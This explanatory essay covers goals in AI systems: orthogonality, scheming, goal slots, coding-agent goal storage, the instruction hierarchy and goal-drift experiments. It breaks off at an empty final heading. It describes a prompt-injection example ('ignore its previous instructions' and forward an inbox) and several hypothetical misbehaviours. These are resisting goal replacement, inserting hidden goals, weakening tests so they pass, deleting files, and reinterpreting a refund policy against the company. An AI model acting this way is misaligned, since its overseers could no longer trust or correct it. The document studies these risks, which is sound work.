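# Explicit goals in current AI systems: prompted agents, value networks and reward models

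## What it means for a system to have a separate goal

Several kinds of AI system contain a part that looks like a statement of what the system is for. A coding agent works from a written instruction. A chess program scores positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and a robot controller may minimise an objective function that an engineer chose. Early writing about AI risk often assumed a similar arrangement, in which the goal sits in one part, a general ability to pursue goals sits in another, and each can vary without the other. Below, "the classical picture" refers to this view.

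Developers train neural networks on data instead of writing their behaviour by hand, and training does not have to produce a network with a separate part for the goal. It is therefore an open question whether the goal-like parts of current systems fit the classical picture, and the answer may differ from one part to the next.

### Some vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a situation into an action or a probability for each action. A world model is a component that predicts what will follow from an action. Reward is the number that scores an outcome or a step during training or planning. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a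 win and 0 for any other result.

A value function estimates the total reward expected from a situation onwards, and a value network is a neural network trained to make this estimate. The value of a situation s is V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where the r's are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A chess player two moves from delivering checkmate has received no reward yet, but the position already has a high value.

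A critic is a value function that developers train alongside a policy to judge whether the policy's actions did better or worse than expected. The Dreamer algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) uses separate networks for the world model, the critic and the policy (the "actor"). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the training rule for this family of algorithms. The rule subtracts the critic's estimate from the return, which is roughly the reward that followed in a simulated run. Training then makes the action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

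Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model is a network that developers train on such judgements, from humans or other AI systems, to score outputs, and the scores are then used as reward. A language-model agent is usually a model plus a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and a task.

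Philosophers distinguish final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. For an ideal chess player, winning is a final goal and controlling the centre is an instrumental one.

### Intelligence and goals as two axes

The standard statement of the classical picture is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues for what he calls the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A very intelligent system could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of maximising the number of paperclips.

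Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could believe every truth about what is good and have no motivation to act on it. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, for instance if a strong enough standing desire could override any motivation such beliefs produce.

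The question matters because, on the classical picture, a system could know human values perfectly and still pursue something else. Its knowledge of those values would be part of its intelligence, so learning more about them would not change its goal.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible and leaves open how they work inside. The classical picture makes the further claim that the goal and the ability sit in different parts of the system, and a person can reject that claim while accepting the thesis. Bostrom considers a highly intelligent system with no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires, and says the thesis could hold for it too, provided someone could build it to pursue any given final goal. He also notes that the thesis does not imply that giving a system a chosen goal is easy in practice.

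### Goal slots and messy goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, calls the two parts the "goal slot" and the "goal-pursuing engine". The slot holds the goal, and the engine is the rest of the system, including the world model, means-end reasoning and other skills. When people compare AI systems with different goals, they generally hold the engine constant and vary the goal. They tend to picture training in the same way, as a change to the slot that smoothly turns the whole engine towards a new objective.

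Trained networks may not divide this way. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of the same study, Carlsmith calls a system clean if its workings separate into a goal and an engine. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a "tangled kludge" of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in its own circumstances, and it is hard to say which of them are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith treats the difference as a matter of degree and admits to not being fully clear about it. Humans fall somewhere in between. A person can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task, but may also reach into a cookie jar without having decided to.

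Varied environments favour explicit reasoning about ends and means, while the need for speed in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but then do badly with cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI to stay messy to some extent, because every real system has limited resources and experience. Nate Soares, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope all doubt that training will produce a clean slot for goals, though Soares disagrees with the other two about what this implies for risk.

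Carlsmith illustrates a practical consequence of messiness with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a compassionate animal-rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing the work efficiently. They have the same general abilities, yet Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. In a mind like Bob's, the goal cannot change without disturbing the skills. The example is an intuition about people, and Carlsmith also offers counterexamples, such as spies who perform well inside governments they despise. A messy system is also not necessarily safe, since humans are messy and some of them seek power.

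In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist describes a stricter version of the classical picture that much writing on AI alignment assumes. In this version, an artificial general intelligence has a single terminal, or final, goal. The goal is a fixed part of the system's structure, and nothing that happens inside the system changes it. The system's outermost loop is an optimisation process that aims at this goal. It decides which skills to use and when, and the routines that carry out those skills don't control it. If such a system plays chess, an internal routine for winning at chess explains its strong play, while the outer loop only decides that playing chess now serves the terminal goal.

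Nostalgebraist's objection is that humans have no such outer loop. Their goals drift, often with their approval, and they are very capable all the same. The answers to the post disagree about how much this matters:

- One answer is that unstable goals tend to become stable, because a system that keeps undoing its own work loses influence. The example is Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon and has reason, as a human, to chain up the werewolf or find a cure.
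- Another is that a learning system has something closer to a spread of possible goals, and that the situation determines which of them are active.
- A third is that a mind with shifting goals would still pursue most of the things that are useful for nearly any goal, so the case for concern never needed the outer loop.

Someone who gives the last answer can still conclude that advanced AI may be dangerous, but has to give up the claim at issue here, that there is one goal in one place.

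### A case with apples and coins

In a very small example of clean separation, a system can take one of two actions, and each action yields either an apple or a coin.

| | Chance of an apple | Chance of a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Action B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The table is the system's world model. Its goal is a pair of utilities, which are numbers for how much an apple and a coin are worth to it. For each action, the system multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome and adds the results, then takes the action with the higher total. With utilities (1, 0), which count only apples, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.3, so the system takes A. If the utilities change to (0, 1) and the table stays the same, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.7, so the system takes B.

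The individual numbers have no meaning on their own. Utilities of (5, 3) give A a score of 4.6 and B a score of 3.6, which again selects A, and A wins whenever an apple counts for more than a coin. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward or utility is like a piece of notation that expresses a preference between ways of behaving. They also report a proof that in any finite environment of a standard kind, there is some division of behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward can express if it depends only on the most recent step. A system that can store only this kind of reward therefore cannot represent every goal.

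A second system has no table and no utilities, but has learned through practice to choose A. Nobody could tell the two systems apart by watching them collect apples. If apples lose their worth, the first system switches to B as soon as someone changes its utilities, while the second keeps choosing A until someone retrains it. Psychologists use the same idea with animals. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a rat learns the way to water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, that is evidence of a habit.

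Watching a system's choices without intervening reveals much less about its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the example of a mouse that moves towards cheese. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its movement doesn't show which. If the maze contains no cheese, random wandering looks the same as a search for it. They find related problems in methods that look for goals in a network's internal states, since someone must still decide how to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be too strong where a goal is written down and an experimenter can edit it, as in the apples-and-coins system, but even there it is hard to decide how specifically to describe the goal.

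### Five tests

The apples-and-coins case suggests five questions to ask of any goal-like part of a system. They serve as working criteria for the comparisons that follow, though none of the works discussed above proposes them as a set. A part may meet some of the criteria but not others, or meet one only partly.

**A goal is separate if a distinct part of the system represents it.** In the example, that part is the pair of utilities. *General agents contain world models* (2025) includes this separation in its formal definition of an agent, a map that takes the situation and the goal as separate inputs and returns an action. A system can meet that definition without a general mechanism for pursuing goals, because a list with one memorised rule for apples and another for coins would also satisfy it.

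It is harder to tell whether a language model has a separate goal inside it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for an internal state that appears before an action, allows different ways of carrying it out and lasts until the action is done. They studied a coding model with 32 billion parameters as it worked through a list of small tasks. They found such a state in the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing. The model apparently keeps working out the next step afresh from the instructions and the code already written, rather than storing the goal and carrying it along. With these heads cut off from the text, the model could still do most of the tasks, because other heads made up for the loss. Cutting off 250 heads reduced its success sharply. The clearest statement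 of the goal in this system is therefore the text of the prompt, and the network's contribution is spread over many components.

A goal is **replaceable** if someone can change it without retraining the system or making it less competent. The apples-and-coins system fully meets this test, since its predictions are as good after the change as before. Bob would fail it. A real system could land in between, for example by accepting any goal of a familiar type but doing poorly with others.

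A part is **controlling** if the system's behaviour follows it, including in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a new action C gives an apple with probability 0.9. The system with utilities (1, 0) takes C as soon as the table includes it, while the system with the habit keeps choosing A. A part can also specify one goal while the system's behaviour serves another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misgeneralisation" for a training failure in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new data.

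Interventions give the best evidence of control. Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what the larger set of 250 heads read from the task description, substituting a different task for the one in the prompt. The model then wrote code for the substituted task in about 94% of cases, as judged by another language model. This is strong control, but only over the next step in short programming exercises.

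A goal is **final** if the system pursues it for its own sake and keeps it. Suppose the system takes A only because apples sell for coins. Until the price of apples falls, it behaves exactly like a system that pursues apples for their own sake.

Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. In the example, a system that keeps the utilities (1, 0) can expect eight apples over ten more choices, while one that someone resets to (0, 1) can expect three. A planner that could foresee the reset and act on the forecast would count it as a loss of five apples by its present utilities. The system in the example can't foresee the reset, because its table covers only A and B, so it wouldn't resist having its goal rewritten. But once a system can predict its own future, having a final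 goal gives it a reason to resist having that goal replaced. Bostrom lists exceptions, including an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, and an agent whose final goals include becoming a different kind of agent.

**Is the goal's meaning independent of what the system has learned?** The utilities refer to apples and coins, so something has to determine what counts as an apple. In a board game, the rules determine what counts as a win, regardless of what the program has learned. But if a trained network has to recognise the apples, a wax apple that fools the network satisfies the goal as the system applies it. Part of the goal's content then lies in the network, outside the slot. One of the answers in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* quotes a similar point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that preferences may be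 hard to read when they consist of neural networks acting on a picture of the world built by other neural networks.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims more broadly that orthogonality does not apply to language models. The argument is that these models learn from human writing to select answers that are likely to satisfy people, and such answers typically have to be both factually correct and good by human standards, so the selection never separates knowledge from values. This does not refute Bostrom, because the way one kind of system usually responds does not limit which agents are possible. It is a stronger objection to the classical picture as a description of the systems people use now. Even then, it relies on a model's default behavior, which a written instruction or further training may change while leaving the knowledge in place.

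## How a written goal directs a language-model agent

A language-model agent gets its goal as text that someone types, and the scaffold includes that text in the model's input each time it calls the model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a useful example because the company publishes its source code and has explained in some detail how it works.

### One task from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows an example in which a programmer asks Codex to "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", the file that introduces a software project. The scaffold places this request at the end of a longer prompt. The prompt begins with a system message from OpenAI, a list of tools and some general instructions for that particular model. Next come rules about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the programmer,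 and a note of the current folder. Every message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

The model then outputs either a final message to the programmer or a request to use a tool. Here it outputs a request to run a command that displays the README. Codex runs the command, adds the request and the command's output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times and stops when the model outputs a message without a tool request.

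Codex resends the conversation with each call instead of relying on OpenAI's server to store it. If the model still has the request for a diagram at the fiftieth call, Codex has sent that request fifty times. This fits Sen Sharma and colleagues' study of a coding model's internals, which found that the model seemed to work out each next step afresh from its instructions.

Corrections also go at the end of the prompt. In Bolin's example, the programmer replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and Codex appends the reply and leaves the original request in place. The goal is now the original request as amended by the reply, and the model has to combine the two.

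For longer tasks, the model can call a planning tool that records a list of steps. This call is added to the history as text, like any other, so the next time the model runs, it reads its own sub-goals along with the request they are meant to serve.

In symbols, the agent at step t chooses

aₜ ~ π(a | hₜ, g)

where g is the goal text, hₜ is the history so far and aₜ is a tool call or a message. The tool's result oₜ then joins the history, so that hₜ₊₁ consists of hₜ, aₜ and oₜ. The policy π is the language model, and its weights are the same for every goal. A programmer who wants a list of security flaws instead of a diagram changes g and nothing else. The goal text is therefore separate, and it is replaceable, at least among the kinds of task the model can do.

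The notation makes the division between g and h look a little cleaner than it is. The network receives both in one long sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. A sentence in a file the agent opens reaches the network in the same form as a sentence the programmer typed. Only the role labels and the context distinguish them.

### Long tasks and stored goals

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and the history of a long task eventually exceeds that limit. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Programmers call this compaction. In an early version, the model wrote a summary that replaced everything before it. Codex now gets a shortened list of items from OpenAI's server, including an encrypted one that the user can't read and that is meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation.

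Codex still falls back on a readable summary with models from companies other than OpenAI, according to *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, a page on an independent blog (Vaughan, 2026). The next model call starts from the summary and about 20,000 tokens of recent text. Codex labels the summary as a user message, so the model's own paraphrase ranks above its other messages.

Compaction can therefore change the goal. If the original request drops out of the prompt, the model works from a paraphrase of it. Any condition the paraphrase leaves out, such as an instruction not to change part of the code, no longer has any effect.

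Coding agents now let users store a goal outside the history. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes the /goal command, which saves an objective with the current conversation, along with its status, a budget and a record of progress. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Goal Mode* that the feature was experimental at first and later became the default. When the agent finishes a stretch of work and nothing else is waiting, Codex checks whether the goal is still active and within budget. If it is, Codex prompts the model to continue, and the model must compare the objective with evidence such as test results before declaring success.

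One of OpenAI's example goals is to bring a checkout service's response time below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests still pass. Reducing it from 180 to 135 milliseconds doesn't complete the goal, and neither does a faster version that fails the tests. The model can start a goal or mark one complete, but only the user or the surrounding program can pause, resume or remove it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar command. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* says that each session can have one active goal of up to 4,000 characters, and that a new goal replaces the old one. If a session ends early, resuming it restores the goal. After most turns, a second, smaller model reads the goal and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the working model receives the smaller model's reason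 as guidance for its next turn. The smaller model can't run commands or open files, so it judges only from what the working model has put into the conversation, and a mistaken report of success could mislead it.

These stored goals are the closest thing in current products to the goal slot of the classical picture. A user can view the goal and change it with one command. But they are a poor match for a final goal in Bostrom's sense, because they end when the task is complete. Once an agent finishes the checkout task, no stored goal directs it to keep the service fast next week.

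A stored goal also has no effect unless the scaffold keeps putting it into the prompt. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, May 2026) listed a fault in which compaction in the middle of a turn could leave out the text that keeps the agent on its goal. The stored goal would still be intact, but the agent would be working without it. The post recommended breaking large goals into smaller ones with tighter budgets.

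### Why the model acts on the text

A language model can continue any text, including text in which nobody obeys instructions. It acts on a goal in its prompt because its developer trained it to do so. The training also has to teach it which text to treat as instructions. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an email assistant might open a message that tells it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

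In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that such attacks work because models tend to give all text the same priority. They proposed a ranking in which system messages come first, then users' messages, then text from tools such as web browsers. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a developer's car-sales assistant should speak Spanish if a user asks, but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

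The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to follow the ranking using two kinds of example. For instructions that fit together, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed them at different ranks. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if there was no other way to proceed. The model's resistance to attempts to bypass its safety training rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no such attempts. The model also became more likely to refuse or ignore some harmless requests.

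OpenAI later added a rank for developers, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule in terms of sets. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids the model from revealing a PIN, the developer asks for answers in Spanish, and the user asks for the PIN. The first instruction rules out every response that reveals the PIN, and the second rules out those that aren't in Spanish. None of the remaining responses reveals the PIN, so the user's request has no effect.

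The rule is exact, but a network learns only to approximate it. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, by reinforcement learning on conflicts like this one. Another model wrote the lower-ranked message, tried it on the model in training and revised it to be more effective. A short program scored the final response, for example by checking whether a secret appeared in it. Across 16 benchmarks, the average rate at which the model kept to the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted their methods, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On one test of conflicts between system and developer messages it stayed at 86%, and a measure of how much users like the model's answers fell slightly.

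The apples-and-coins system is built so that its goal determines its choice, whereas a language-model agent follows its goal text because it has learned to, and the figures above show that it sometimes fails to do so. Measuring how firmly agents keep to a goal over a longer task requires separate experiments.

That disposition also limits how much of the agent's behaviour a user can change by writing a new goal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, sets root rules, mostly prohibitions, that no prompt can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages rank lowest and have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. Under this ranking, a plan the model wrote earlier shouldn't outweigh the request it was meant to serve.

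OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. The company wants them to work out which instructions apply and follow them. The same article acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, where it would use the same prompt text differently.

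### An argument that language agents are safer

A language-model agent can keep its beliefs, desires and plans in files written in ordinary English. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that such agents greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe in which people lose control of advanced AI. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each character has a written backstory and a growing record of what it has seen. A language model reads the important entries and plans the character's day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

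They claim that such agents ease three familiar problems. One is reward misspecification, in which the reward a designer writes fails to capture what the designer wants. Researchers in one experiment wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it. With a language agent, the designer can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's common sense.

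Another problem is goal misgeneralization. An agent trained to open chests with keys when keys are scarce may keep collecting them even when it has more than it needs, because training has made collecting keys a goal in itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent whose written goal is to open chests to collect only as many keys as it can use. If two features, such as a colour and a shape, always occur together in training, the designer can tell a language agent which one matters.

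The remaining problem is that people can't easily understand why a neural network acts as it does. A language agent's network is just as opaque, but its goals and plans are sentences that anyone can read. The philosophers compare this to how people explain one another's behaviour by giving reasons, without knowing what the neurons are doing.

To illustrate how much this could matter, they start from an earlier estimate by Carlsmith, which multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on advanced AI and the preceding steps. They then reduce the first three probabilities, in one version by large factors and in another by modest ones.

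| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems seek power in very damaging ways | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity loses control | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
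| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The reductions are assumptions about what "very substantially" and "moderately" might mean, and nobody has measured them. The figure in the third row depends on people being able to detect and disable a dangerous agent by reading its plans. If they couldn't, the figure would return to 0.40, and the large reduction would give a total of about 0.5% instead of 0.05%. Most of the case therefore depends on the model taking the goal as its author meant it and on the written record showing what the agent is doing.

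### How well the premises hold

The Lego example is persuasive about what language models know, since a capable model does understand that flipping a brick over isn't stacking it. But the argument works only if the model also uses this knowledge to serve the person who wrote the goal, and that comes from training. Developers still have to specify rewards and worry about what the model learns from them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves give the example of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that explained how to steal without getting caught, apparently because it had learned to be helpful whether or not the request was harmful.

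In a more recent example, *IH-Challenge*, Guo and colleagues had to design training tasks that the model couldn't pass with a shortcut, such as refusing whenever it sees a password. A model that learned this shortcut would pass many tests of respect for the hierarchy while following a different rule. The person who writes the goal no longer has to design a reward, but the model's developer does, and any mistake in that reward affects every goal that anyone later gives the model.

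Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether a future model, which they call GPT-10, might develop its own goals and insert them into the plans it writes. They think this is unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it would have no incentive to answer misleadingly and would not know which answers would steer the agent.

That description fit some agents in 2023, when a program might prompt a general-purpose model to rate the importance of a memory without stating what the rating was for, but it doesn't fit Codex. Before the user's request, Codex's prompt lists the tools the model can operate, the folders it can write to and when it must get permission. The *Model Spec* also includes guidance for models that take actions in the world. None of this shows that current models have hidden goals, but a model's lack of information about its role can no longer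 count as a safeguard.

They also reply that the weights don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would have to be in the agent's written memory, where people could find it. This argument still has some force, because people can inspect the commands Codex runs and the files it edits. But Codex also passes encrypted records of the model's reasoning from one call to the next, and the result of compaction is encrypted too. Users can't read these, even if OpenAI can.

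A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 argued for an answer the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. They tried to reproduce the result with GPT-4 and couldn't. They also suggest that a less capable model could grade how dangerous each plan is. The checker in Claude Code is similar, but it decides whether the work is finished.

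### Agents that reason about their goals

Around the same time, some writers on AI alignment made a wider case for goals in natural language. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the dangerous part of an AI would be a trained network that nobody could read. In a language-model agent, people write the scaffold by hand, and much of the planning happens in English. A designer can put ethical goals next to the task and have the agent weigh them against each other, much as a person would. The scaffold can check each plan against those goals and call in a human if the plan would break them, change them or take the system out of human control. Supporters did not claim that this solved the whole problem, and they acknowledged that a model's words might come to differ from the processing behind them.

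An agent that can reason in words about how to reach its goals can also reason about what those goals are, which creates a difficulty. Suppose a company tells a customer-service agent to resolve complaints within the refund policy. After several hundred cases, the agent notices that the policy itself causes most complaints. It concludes that the real purpose of its job is to help customers, and that applying the policy strictly defeats this purpose. It records this conclusion in its memory, and later model calls start from it. Each step looks reasonable, and neither the model's weights nor the company's instruction has changed.

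Protecting the goal from edits, as Codex does by not letting the model clear a stored goal, wouldn't prevent this. The customer-service agent changes its view of what the instruction is for without clearing or rewriting anything. OpenAI's rule that a model's own messages have no authority is more relevant, since under that rule the agent's recorded conclusion shouldn't override the company's instruction. But the *Model Spec* also asks models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, which requires them to think about its purpose. It is hard to train a model to think about purpose enough to be useful but never so much that it arrives at a different goal.

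### What the words mean to the model

Even a model that never revises its goal has to interpret it. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI lists this under misaligned goals, alongside cases where a third party misleads the assistant. As a remedy, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and to ask when it is unsure.

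Another remedy is to write the goal more carefully. OpenAI's guide to goals in Codex calls "Improve performance" weak and recommends a measurable result, a way to verify it and a list of things that must not get worse. This leaves the model less to guess, but it also makes the goal more like the Lego robot's reward, because an agent can meet a precise condition without doing what the writer wanted. An agent told to make all the tests pass could do so by weakening the tests. Anthropic's guide suggests adding constraints such as a ban on modifying other test files, but the writer has to think of each one in advance. Most real instructions need both this foresight and the model's understanding of what the writer wants.

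Some goals have no single correct reading. OpenAI says the instruction to be "helpful and safe" involves value judgements on which people disagree, so greater intelligence alone can't settle what it requires. A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's post raised a related concern that a model's reading of an old goal may stop making sense if the world comes to contain things for which the model has no adequate concept. People might then have to supply new training data to correct that reading.

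The meaning of the goal text therefore depends on what the model has learned, so the text does poorly on the last of the five tests. For example, only the network determines what the agent will treat as a clean desktop. Claude Code uses one network to do the work and another to judge it, and the two may interpret the same goal differently. Switching to a different model may also change the goal, even if the prompt stays the same.

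## How firmly agents keep to the goals they are given

A goal in an agent's prompt can be easy to find and replace, yet have little control over what the agent does. Experiments since 2025 have found three main ways a written goal can fail. Its influence can weaken as the agent's history grows, so that the agent acts differently on its fortieth step than on its first. A conflicting disposition from training, such as a reluctance to expose personal data, can override it. The agent can also follow the goal too literally and do things that the person who wrote it would not have accepted.

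### Drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having language models manage a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. The system message told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent traded quarter by quarter, and each share suited only one of these goals. It also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns, but none directly told it to change its goal.

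The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent put into suitable companies in the baseline, and φ_e is the share under pressure, then

drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if this is negative.

An agent that invests 80% of its money suitably when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

One study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, with 20 runs for each condition. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

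Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted their goal. A fund manager who is told to maximise profit and then hears from clients that they care about emissions might reasonably wonder what the instruction was meant to include, and the stronger wording removes that doubt.

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to its real goal of low emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the agents were at returning to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens, and its new purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. In general, the agents were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

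The researchers then altered the histories to find out why the agents drifted. In one test, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Almost every model drifted much less, so distance from the goal text can't explain much of the drift.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its replies with random strings. An agent that imitated its own past replies would write nonsense, which counts as maximum drift. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original simulation tended to do worst. The researchers concluded that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their earlier actions.

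The paper calls this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies nonsense hasn't adopted a rival goal, since it no longer pursues any goal. But the explanation fits the way these agents work, because after 30 quarters the history the model reads contains many examples of what the agent usually does. Copying those examples keeps the agent on course if they fit the goal, but works against the goal if the agent has to change direction.

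### Histories from other agents

The models in that study date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran Gemini and Claude both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts. Their measure was based on the portfolio at each step:

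drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in suitable shares, M is the money in unsuitable ones and T is the total. Drift is 0 if all the money is in suitable shares and 1 if it is all in unsuitable ones. An agent can return to 0 by correcting its portfolio, whereas the earlier measure added up all its past purchases.

When the profit goal was strongly worded, every newer model kept to it with almost no drift through 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal in the system message.

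When the inherited history also included a 32-quarter phase with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares, although they were prompted to use the whole budget. The earlier study found similar trouble with selling. Unclear instructions may partly explain the failure to sell, because GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held.

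These results matter for any system that hands work from one agent to another or lets a user switch models during a conversation. The new agent receives the unchanged goal text, along with a record of the previous agent failing to follow it.

Training a model to rank instructions by their source doesn't reliably prevent inherited drift. In a separate test by Menon and colleagues, the system message asked for profit and the next user message asked for low emissions. Both GPT-5 models followed the system message in every run. Qwen3 followed it next most often, even though it was one of the models most prone to inherited drift. Gemini and the standard version of Claude mostly followed the user, yet they had resisted drift better than Qwen3 in several other settings. One likely reason is that this training teaches a model which speaker to obey when instructions conflict, while an inherited history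 consists mostly of actions, such as past trades.

Another experiment tested whether the goal could be replaced. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited the system message to ask for low emissions instead. They counted the new goal as adopted if the agent's average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8 over the next ten quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did Claude in thinking mode. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude consistently failed to switch. Changing the goal in the system message was not enough to redirect these two models, because the record of their earlier behaviour still favoured the old goal.

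The trading runs are short compared with some of the work agents now do. Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Backlund and Petersson in which an agent manages a vending machine. Performance varied widely between models, and even capable ones could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Such a failure isn't necessarily goal drift, since an agent can lose track of its business while still trying to run it well.

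### Trained values against the prompt

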